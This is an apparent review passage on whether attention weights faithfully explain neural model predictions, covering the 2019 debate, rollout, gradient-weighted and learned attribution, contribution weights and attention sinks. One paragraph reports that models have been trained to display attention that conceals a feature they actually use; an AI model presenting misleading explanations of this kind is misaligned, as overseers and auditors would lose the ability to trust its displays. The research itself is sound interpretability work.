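| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
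| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better in the simple network than equal weights or weights that network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary and tend to pick out words that are informative for the task. This doesn't establish that the LSTM itself relied on those words, because its hidden states could have carried the same evidence to other positions in the text.

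The adversarial LSTM in the last row came from their answer to the per-text search. They trained a whole new model to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The adversary has much less freedom because one set of parameters now has to work for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention is considerably harder to change without affecting predictions than the original search had suggested.

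But the adversaries largely succeeded. On long film reviews, one reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such adversaries exist for some tasks and that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true account of a prediction.

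They argue that ordinary attention learns something real, since the adversaries' weights guided the simple network poorly. But on long film reviews, the adversary classified about as well as the original model, even though its weights were worse for the simple network than equal weights (0.700 against 0.863). A model can evidently be accurate while its attention falls on uninformative words. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports that researchers have also trained models to show attention that conceals a feature the models use.

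Tutek and Šnajder doubted that the trained adversary was a good test. An adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes is likely to learn similar patterns, and so similar attention, which would make attention look more stable than it is. They also pointed out that a large divergence in attention may mean only that the adversary found another reasonable set of words to attend to.

### Which claims survived

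The low correlations are still valid measurements, but later researchers questioned what they mean. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes work by Neely and colleagues in which various explanation methods agreed little with one another. Treating disagreement with gradients as a failure of attention assumes that gradients are nearly right. We think this criticism is weaker for leave-one-out, which directly measures what happens when a word is missing. But leave-one-out can still miss important words, because if either of two words is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing.

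The claim that very different weights can support the same prediction also held up for whole trained models on some tasks, though less often and less dramatically than the first experiments suggested. The broader claim that attention is not explanation did not hold up for every model and task. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that whether it held depended on the dataset, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

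### Three meanings of "explanation"

Some of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". In their experiments with altered weights, Jain and Wallace treat an explanation as the only possible account of a prediction, or nearly so. By that standard, if two very different heatmaps go with the same output, neither can be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this requirement is reasonable for anyone who wants to understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs.

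Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people normally use attention as "an explanation", not "the explanation". A review may contain five damning phrases, any of which would justify a negative rating, and a heatmap that marks one of them is not false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this argument and accepted that a sufficient but incomplete explanation may be good enough for some purposes, but they thought that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

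Developers still rely on this argument. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites it to justify showing attention over the sentences of a legal case. The paper also tests how predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed, which justifies the display better than the argument alone.

An explanation can also be an account that a person finds convincing, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The 2019 experiments do not count against attention in this sense, since none of them involved people judging the heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a system that forecasts rain because the god of thunder is angry. If the system works that way, this is the faithful explanation, however implausible, and the system's designer needs to know it.

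To rule out that a system relied on certain words, an overseer needs a nearly complete explanation of its output, and the 2019 results give no reason to expect one from attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that reads court documents and recommends whether to release a prisoner on bail, where it would be unfair if the decision depended on words that indicate race. An auditor has a reason to investigate if the display highlights those words, but learns little if it doesn't, because an explanation that is one of several can leave out words that also affected the recommendation.

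### How far the results extend

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small recurrent classifiers with a single attention step. The correlations and F1 scores above therefore don't show how faithful an attention display is for a current language model, which has many heads and layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also notes the debate's focus on classification, and intervenes directly on attention in models that generate text.

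It is unclear whether shuffling attention weights should hurt larger models more or less than smaller ones. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder added recurrent layers below the attention step. On long film reviews, the performance drop from shuffling shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, so more mixing of information between tokens made the final attention weights matter less. In a transformer, though, tokens also exchange information through attention, so disturbing it throughout the network is more likely to do damage.

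The effect of shuffling attention weights also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling them usually left the prediction correct when a model classified a single text, but not when it had to relate two texts, such as a passage and a question about it. Moderating individual posts resembles the single-text tasks, where attention explained predictions poorly, while answering a clinician's question about a patient's record is closer to the two-text tasks.

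The results are probably least damaging to the original attention pooling used in pathology. It describes each patch separately, much like the simple text models in which attention agreed best with other measures. Heatmaps from pathology models that let patches exchange information before pooling could have the same problem as the recurrent classifiers.

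## The case for using attention after correction

Attention weights can contain useful information even when they fail as explanations. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) rejects equating attention with explanation, but derives a better measure from the same weights. Researchers who take this middle position combine attention with other quantities and check the result by removing parts of the input. Their methods differ mainly in which other quantities they use.

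### Attention rollout

A display of last-layer weights ignores the mixing that took place in earlier layers. It also ignores the residual connection, which adds each token's previous vector to the output of the attention step, so that a token keeps much of what it already held. Abnar and Zuidema's method, attention rollout, allows for both. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the resulting table $A_l$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1, and multiplies the tables together:

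$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I,\qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L\cdots\hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

Suppose a two-layer classifier reads the words "denies pain" and a classification token. In layer 1, "pain" gives 0.8 of its attention to "denies" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the classification token gives 0.2 to "denies" and 0.8 to "pain". A display of the last layer would show "pain" with four times the weight of "denies".

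After the half-and-half mixing, "pain" takes 0.4 from "denies" and 0.6 from itself in layer 1. In layer 2, the classification token takes 0.5 from itself, 0.1 from "denies" and 0.4 from "pain". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes the matrix product as a sum over paths. Information from "denies" reaches the classification token directly (0.1 × 1) and through "pain" (0.4 × 0.4), for a total of 0.26. Information from "pain" has only one path, worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so "denies" now contributes slightly more.

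The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and the ranking depends on it. With a residual share of 0.9, the totals would be 0.074 for "pain" and 0.026 for "denies", which reverses the order again. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the share an adjustable setting. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) argues that the two routes differ in importance and uses gradients to weight them.

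Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. They compared how attention ranked the words with how a form of leave-one-out ranked them, one that blanks out each word instead of deleting it. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. However, raw attention had a correlation of 0.69 in the first layer, where information from different words has not yet mixed. On a larger model that classifies film reviews, they compared attention with gradients, and rollout raised the last-layer correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

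Rollout needs no extra run of the network. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much information could pass through. It scored about the same on the verb task (0.70), but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that process text only from left to right, as most current language models do, unless someone adjusts the weights first.

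*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout tracks how a vision transformer moves information more closely than gradient-based maps do. But a classifier may make little use of the information that reaches it. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, which contribution weights take into account. It does not suit every transformer either, and the study could not apply it to the vision transformer Swin, which restricts attention to small windows and has no classification token.

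### Keeping the attention that affects a chosen output

Like raw attention, rollout produces the same map for every possible output, so a radiologist would see the same heatmap for pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Chefer, Gur and Wolf also objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) that rollout does not separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel out can add up to a high score.

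They proposed weighting attention by its effect on one output. A simpler version of their method appears in Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). As with Grad-CAM, the user names an output, such as "pneumonia", but the software computes a gradient for every attention weight. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then accumulates the results layer by layer in a table R, which starts as the identity matrix:

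$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of }(\nabla A \odot A)^{+},\qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means dropping negative values. A head might concentrate on a text label in the corner of an X-ray. If changing that head's weights would not change the pneumonia score, their gradients are zero and the head adds nothing to the map. In rollout, it would count as much as any other head.

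Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version on a vision transformer, using 50,000 everyday photographs. This version multiplies the gradients by relevance scores traced back from the output instead of by the attention weights. In one test they masked the highest-ranked pixels first, so with a good map accuracy should fall quickly. In the other they masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, so accuracy should stay high for longer. The figures below are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent.

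| Map | Highest-ranked first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Correction improved on raw attention in both tests, and corrected attention also did better in a 2026 clinical benchmark, covered in a later section. But rollout, which uses no gradients, achieved more than half of the improvement in one test and nearly all of it in the other. The stronger reason to use gradients is that they produce a separate map for each output.

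Because the method drops negative products, the map still cannot show evidence against a diagnosis. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole region. The method requires one extra backward pass for each output the user wants to examine.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

Some heads may track the words that matter to an answer while others attend to something unrelated. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used experiments to find out how much to rely on each one. They blocked attention to a random half of the input tokens and recorded how likely the model still was to produce the same response. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and then fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicted the effect of the missing text:

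$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

Here $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head h gives to a piece of text s, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_h$ is the coefficient for that head.

In one example, a language model read a football report and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned scores picked out words related to the answer. Across several datasets and three models, the learned scores consistently predicted the effects of removal better than averaged attention or gradients. They did about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra model runs per response.

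The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. Using the method on another model requires fitting new coefficients. The formula also assumes that the effects of separate pieces of text add up, so it can misjudge two sentences that matter only in combination.

Even an accurate score measures only how much a source sentence influenced the model's output, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish from whether the sentence supports that output. A sentence in a patient's record may lead a model to write a claim that the sentence fails to support or even contradicts. A clinician who sees the sentence highlighted still has to read it and compare it with the claim.

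### The strongest result on deletion tests

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models that reason about images in writing before they answer. They divided each image into regions and learned one coefficient per attention head. To test the scores, they blocked the model's access to regions and measured the change in the log probability of the text it had written.

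The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the four models, and results on radiology questions. The coefficients for the radiology test came from ordinary images, with no retraining. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, and "drop" is the fall in log probability after blocking the five highest-scoring regions. AttnLRP traces relevance backwards through the network.

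| Method | Agreement | Drop | Agreement, radiology | Drop, radiology | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 2.60 |
| Learned attention | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.024 |

A drop of 1.00 means the text became about 37% as likely as before, compared with 75% for a drop of 0.29. Averaged attention's agreement score was not far above that of random scores, which probably reached 0.31 because blocking more regions tends to do more damage, whichever regions they are. The learned scores matched AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the time, which is good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence that averaging loses.

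The comparison gives the learned scores an advantage, because Kang and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the effects of blocking attention and then tested them on the same kind of effect, while AttnLRP had no such training. Painting over parts of the image would be a more independent test. The training material also matters, since coefficients learned only from maths problems reached an agreement of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for coefficients learned from documents.

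A more serious problem for oversight is that the scores are less accurate when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs an accurate display. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When its reasoning led to a wrong answer, the match between predicted and actual effects worsened about a fifth of the way through. This change might serve as a warning, but detecting it requires the blocking experiments that the method was designed to avoid.

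### Blocking attention to a reasoning step

An attention weight comes from a single run of a model, so it doesn't show what the model would have produced if the weight had been different. Blocking attention tests this by running the model again and comparing the outputs. The software sets the chosen tokens' scores to minus infinity before softmax, which has the same effect on the weights as the zeroing and rescaling that Serrano and Smith used. In the earlier example, where "pain" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to "denies", "chest" and itself, blocking "denies" would leave 0.73 for "chest" and 0.27 for "pain". The text and the model's parameters stay the same, so the block must have caused any change in the output.

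Researchers have applied this to chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes Thought Anchors, a method by Bogdan and colleagues that suppresses all attention to one sentence or deletes the sentence. The method then measures how much the model's predictions change at every token of each later sentence. The result is a table of which sentences affected which others.

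Wei and colleagues' own method deletes each step and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. To test it, they ranked the steps by these effects, removed up to the top 20%, and added up the losses in log probability. On school maths problems with a version of Llama trained for reasoning, their method scored 231 and the better variant of Thought Anchors scored 196. On logic puzzles, the scores were 277 and 274. The test also deletes steps, which probably favours their method.

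They also tried a form of blocking that needs less computation, applied in a single layer and followed by a shortcut to the output. It scored 107 on the maths problems, compared with 136 when they asked another language model to rank the steps. Information from a blocked step can still travel through other layers, although the shortcut may also have caused some of the loss. Anyone who offers attention blocking as evidence should therefore state which layers it covered.

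Even when blocking covers every layer, it can miss a step that another step duplicates, as leave-one-out can. Thought Anchors' blocking and Wei and colleagues' deletion both keep the rest of the recorded text, so neither measures what the model would have written if the step had never appeared. A step's influence on the answer also doesn't show that its wording describes the model's internal computation, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether it does.

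Outside auditors often cannot use attention. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that companies offering their models only through closed interfaces do not give users access to attention weights or gradients. An auditor of such a model would depend on the developer to compute the display and explain how it did so.

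### Why corrected and uncorrected maps look alike

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) stretches and rescales rollout scores in the usual way to make a heatmap. Doing the same with raw attention weights would produce a heatmap that looks just as authoritative.

Some of the detail in a map may not come from the model under examination. Kang and colleagues spread each region's score over its patches using the attention map of DINOv3, a separate image model. The finer shading can therefore look precise without reflecting anything the examined model did. Kang and colleagues warn that accurate-looking maps could lead users to trust a flawed system too much.

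In the two-word example, rescaling raw attention would show "pain" in full colour and "denies" with no colour. Rollout would show the opposite, although the scores differ by only 0.02. Raising the residual share to 0.9 would switch the colours back. A clinician checking whether the model had picked up the negation could reach either conclusion, depending on a setting that does not appear on the screen.

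## Whether a large attention weight means a large contribution

Plain attention displays and rollout maps both depend on the assumption that a token with twice the attention weight passes on twice as much information. In a plain-language summary of their work, Cunningham and Cirone say it is misleading to assume that high attention indicates high importance. Anyone with access to a model's internal values can check the assumption for a single attention step by comparing the weights with the vectors they multiply and the resulting output.

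### The three factors

A learned matrix transforms each head's output before it joins the rest of the network. Applying that matrix to every value vector separately gives the same result, so the output $o$ of an attention step is a sum of transformed value vectors $\tilde{v}_j$, each multiplied by its token's attention weight $\alpha_j$:

$$o=\sum_j \alpha_j\tilde{v}_j$$

Cunningham and Cirone measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the output. The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself, so the squared length of the output splits into one term per token:

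$$\|o\|^2=o\cdot o=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(o\cdot\tilde{v}_j)$$

Dividing both sides by $\|o\|^2$ makes the terms sum to 1. Each term is then the token's share of the output, which they call its contribution weight, $c_j$. Since a dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

$$c_j=\frac{\alpha_j\,(o\cdot\tilde{v}_j)}{\|o\|^2}=\alpha_j\times\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o\|}\times\cos\theta_j$$

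The first factor is the attention weight. The second is the length of the transformed value vector relative to the output. The third is alignment, which is 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, 0 if at a right angle and −1 if opposite. An attention display shows only the first factor, so it shows the tokens' relative contributions correctly only if the product of the other two is the same for every token.

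In a layer with several heads, $o$ is the sum of all their outputs, and the contributions of all tokens across all heads sum to 1. Attention weights instead sum to 1 within each head, so a head that adds almost nothing to the layer's output can produce a heatmap as vivid as the dominant head's.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinical note contains "no cough" and a separator, a marker that the software inserts between parts of the input. When updating another token, one attention head gives the separator a weight of 0.7, "cough" 0.2 and "no" 0.1. For simplicity, each token's vector has two entries instead of the usual hundreds or thousands: (−0.2, 0) for the separator, (2, 0) for "cough" and (−1, 3) for "no".

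Multiplying by the weights gives (−0.14, 0), (0.40, 0) and (−0.10, 0.30). These add up to an output of (0.16, 0.30), which has a length of 0.34.

| Token | Attention weight | Weighted length | Relative length | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.47 | −19% |
| "cough" | 0.2 | 0.40 | 5.88 | 0.47 | 55% |
| "no" | 0.1 | 0.32 | 9.30 | 0.69 | 64% |

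Each token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its relative length and its alignment. An attention display would colour the separator most strongly and "no" most weakly, but the contributions rank the tokens in the reverse order. Ranking by weighted length would correct most of this, but it would still put "cough" ahead of "no" because it ignores direction. The vector for "cough" lies entirely along the first axis, where the other two tokens cancel more than half of it, while "no" supplies everything on the second axis.

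A clinician who saw the attention display might worry that the model had ignored the negation. The contributions suggest that "no" affected the output of this step more than any other token. They don't show whether the model treated it as a negation, because that depends on what later layers do with that output.

A negative contribution means that a token's vector points away from the output of one attention step. Readers can easily mistake it for evidence against a diagnosis. The percentages can also become extreme when large vectors nearly cancel. For example, two tokens with weights of 0.5 each and vectors (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0) produce an output of only (0.1, 0), so their contributions are 500% and −400%. A display would need to show such values without suggesting that one word mattered five times as much as everything else combined.

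### Vector length in BERT

The idea of including the value vector goes back to 2020, when Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. Their measure leaves out alignment. They applied it to BERT-base, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence begins with a classification token, [CLS], and has a separator token, [SEP], after each of its two paragraphs.

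Across all layers and heads, the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors, which largely cancelled out the larger weights. Measured by weighted length, separators and punctuation generally contributed little, although earlier researchers, who looked only at the weights, had reported that BERT attends heavily to them.

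For ordinary tokens in BERT, attention weight is almost uncorrelated with vector length (−0.06). A much larger weight should still usually mean a longer weighted vector, because vector lengths in a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, while attention weights can range from almost 0 to almost 1. Correcting for length therefore matters most for separators and punctuation. Correcting for direction could still change the ranking of ordinary tokens.

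Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on translation, where people had marked which German word corresponds to which English word. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and compared the matches with the human markings. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% using attention weights and 60.4% using weighted length. In the best layer, it was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using weighted length.

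The difference in the best layer is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points for attention weights. But weighted length had a practical advantage. The layer with the largest average weighted length also had the fewest errors, so a developer could have found the best layer without human markings. The test measures agreement with people, so it is more direct evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

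### Whether attention follows word frequency

A common claim is that tokens receive more attention mass the more often they occur in ordinary text. If so, a display would mostly highlight common words, whatever the model was doing with them. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by ranking words from most to least frequent, so a positive correlation with rank means a higher value for rarer words.

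Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Rarer words had longer vectors, and BERT reduced the effect of common words by shortening their vectors without lowering their attention weights. When Kobayashi and colleagues excluded special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlation was 0.69 with vector length and rose to 0.28 with attention weight. Among the remaining words, rarer ones received slightly more attention, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

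The claim that more frequent tokens receive more attention probably seems convincing because of punctuation. The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary, and both receive a lot of attention, as do separators. Attention does not follow frequency for words in general.

These averages also hide large differences between heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes a first-layer head in translation models that attends to the rarest word in a sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, it did so in 66% of the sentences whose rarest word was outside the 500 most common. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) reports a head whose attention correlated with word frequency at −0.97, while most other heads in the same layer attended more to punctuation and common function words.

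It is also unclear how far the frequency result extends beyond BERT-base. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) found a related pattern in BERT-base, where common words took in more information from their surroundings than rare words did. The pattern was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in four smaller versions.

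### How much the weight explains in a larger model

Cunningham and Cirone examined how well each factor predicts contribution in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. For educational web text, the table gives R², the share of the variation in contribution that each combination of factors explains. The product of all three factors would have an R² of 1 by definition.

| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token only | All other tokens |
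|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention weight accounts for only 5.5% of the variation in contribution when all tokens are included. Much of the mismatch comes from the first token, an attention sink, which received an average attention weight of 0.708 but made only 0.142 of the contribution. For the other tokens, attention weight is the best single predictor and accounts for 44.9% of the variation. The results on school maths problems were almost the same.

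For these other tokens, adding alignment helps much more than adding length. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. In the five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models it studied, the value vectors of ordinary tokens had nearly the same length within each head. Such small differences in length can't change the order of the tokens much. The two studies match only loosely, because Mudarisov and colleagues measured the vectors before the head's final transformation, which can stretch some directions more than others.

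In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the alignment between a token's vector and the layer's output varied widely, even among tokens with the same attention weight. The average alignment was about 0.01, so a typical vector was almost at a right angle to the output. A token can therefore have a large weight and a long vector and still add little in the output's direction.

Attention does seem to select vectors that partly work together. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the tokens with the largest weights in each head with random sets of the same size, and found that the weighted vectors of the high-attention tokens were more tightly grouped around their sum. But many tokens outside the high-attention set had similar weighted vectors, so the words highlighted in a display may not differ clearly from the other words in what they contribute.

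### The 2026 deletion tests

A more detailed formula is useful to an overseer only if it predicts what happens when information is missing. Cunningham and Cirone tested this on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using school maths problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

They compared four ways of scoring a token:

- its attention weight
- the weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value vector
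- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the size of its contribution, ignoring the sign

For every head and layer, they averaged each token's score over the positions that could attend to it. They then zeroed the transformed value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens in each layer and measured how much this raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In a second test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead.

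On the maths problems, contribution did best in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst overall. Each added piece of information improved the results, and alignment helped most. The order was broadly the same on web text. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tasks such as MMLU and BoolQ for longer when tokens were removed by contribution.

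These results are good evidence that the value vectors matter, but the test measures nearly the same thing as the contribution formula. The test removes a token's weighted vector from the attention sum, and the formula estimates how much that vector adds to the sum. Deleting the word from the text would be a more independent test, and its result would be closer to what a clinician wants to know. The scores also describe a token's average effect on everything after it, whereas an overseer usually asks about one particular answer.

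Cunningham and Cirone also left sink tokens out of the main comparison by excluding any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's. When they allowed these tokens to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. Read literally, this result favors attention, because a score does well on this test if it finds the tokens whose removal does the most damage.

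They regard it as a failure because the damage comes from tokens with no meaning of their own. That is reasonable if the goal is to find which words a model used. But the finding that contribution identifies important tokens better than attention depends on excluding the tokens whose removal does the most damage.

### A practical test from memory management

Engineers have a commercial reason to know which tokens matter. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a long text can fill the available memory. The software then has to discard some of these vectors, and many methods keep those of the tokens that received the most attention.

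In *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, Mai and Kim (2026) ranked tokens by attention weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value vector. In a sample from Mistral-7B, some tokens had long vectors but received little attention, so ranking by attention alone would have discarded them. With space for an average of 128 tokens per head, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.2 on 16 long-text tasks using their method and 43.1 using the best competing method. It scored 49.5 when it kept all tokens.

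Part of the gain may come from how their method divides the storage among heads and layers, since the competing methods divide it differently. Attention weights still seem informative, because methods based mainly on attention preserved most of the full score. A survey of such methods, *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), concludes that token importance "should not be judged by attention scores alone" and recommends vector lengths as an additional signal that takes little computation.

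### Why contribution is not influence

Contribution describes only one attention step, and the rest of the network determines how that step affects the final output. In the worked example, suppose later layers respond only to the first number in the step's output, (0.16, 0.30). "No" had the largest contribution, but nearly all of it went into the second number, which would then have no effect. "No" would influence the final output only by lowering the first number by 0.10.

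The residual connection, which carries over the token's previous vector, also limits what an attention step can change. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each updated vector in BERT-base came from other tokens. The share was 97.1% based on attention weights alone and 85.2% when they included vector lengths. It fell to 22.3% when they also included the residual connection, and to 18.8% after layer normalisation, which rescales the result. Rollout, which assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, gave 48.6%. A token could therefore dominate the attention output but change the updated vector only modestly.

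Other parts of the network can also make up for a missing contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for many individual heads in later layers. So a large contribution may have little influence because the model has another way to reach the same answer.

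A small contribution can also have a large influence. Cunningham and Cirone saw this in Qwen3-8B, which has several sink tokens. Most of the scores ranked some of these tokens low, and removing the lowest-ranked tokens in the test made the model's predictions deteriorate early.

Common words may be another case. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted function words such as "the" and "and" from multiple-choice exam questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. It fell to 41.9% when they deleted only punctuation, and to 40.3% when they had GPT-4o remove only the words and punctuation it classed as unnecessary to the meaning. Some of the loss probably occurred because the remaining text was unfamiliar and ungrammatical, and the experiment removed many words at once. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that words with short vectors have no influence.

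Estimating influence from attention therefore requires combining many steps, and the estimate depends heavily on the method of combining them. *RIFT* (2026) treats the network as an electrical circuit in which larger attention weights let more current through, and estimates a token's influence from the resistance between that token and the answer. On 576 prompts from four models, its scores agreed better with measured influence than those from rollout or attention flow in every planned comparison, with average rank correlations higher by 0.23 to 0.88. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, so a display based on it would have shown only word order.

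## Tokens that collect attention and add little

Attention weight and contribution differ most at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B is an example. Sinks can mislead human overseers because they are often the brightest spots on an attention display, and readers will naturally assume that the brightest spot is the most important.

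### Why attention heads need sinks

Many attention heads are useful only occasionally. A head that links symptoms to negations, for example, is irrelevant to most words in a clinical note, but softmax still makes its weights sum to 1. If 100 words all scored 0, each would get a weight of 0.01, and the head would add the average of their irrelevant value vectors to the token it was updating.

Now suppose the text begins with a start marker that has a score of 8 and a value vector close to zero. Softmax gives the marker a weight of 0.97 and leaves 0.03 for the 100 words combined, so the head adds almost nothing. If one of the words is relevant and scores 12, it takes 0.98 of the weight and the marker's weight drops to 0.02. The sink lets the head stay inactive at most tokens and still respond to a relevant word.

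*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this explanation of sinks as one of the earliest and most influential. In models that process text from left to right, the first token is well placed to become a sink because every later token can attend to it. The explanation predicts that sinks have short value vectors, and Mudarisov and colleagues found this in all five of their language models. The first token's value vector was typically between 5% and 30% as long as others in the same head. It also pointed slightly away from them, so these sinks subtract a little rather than adding nothing.

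Sinks probably don't all arise in the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and reports that other models have sinks even though they lack at least one of these components.

### How common sinks are

In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives more attention than any other in 98% of attention heads, according to Su and colleagues. In BERT, the tokens that collect attention but add little are mostly the classification and separator tokens, and in vision transformers they tend to be patches of plain background.

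Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives extreme attention and carries little information. For the first part of the definition, they give a formula used in earlier work. If $A_{i,j}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and the text has L tokens, then token j is a sink when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_{i,j}>\tau\,\mu$$

Here μ is the average total per token, and τ is a large number such as 1,000. Because the weights for each update sum to 1, μ is always 1. With τ at 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify, so a short clinical note would have no sinks under this rule. The formula also doesn't test whether a token contributes little, which is the second part of the definition, and a token can receive extreme attention while contributing a great deal.

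### The same pattern in two kinds of model

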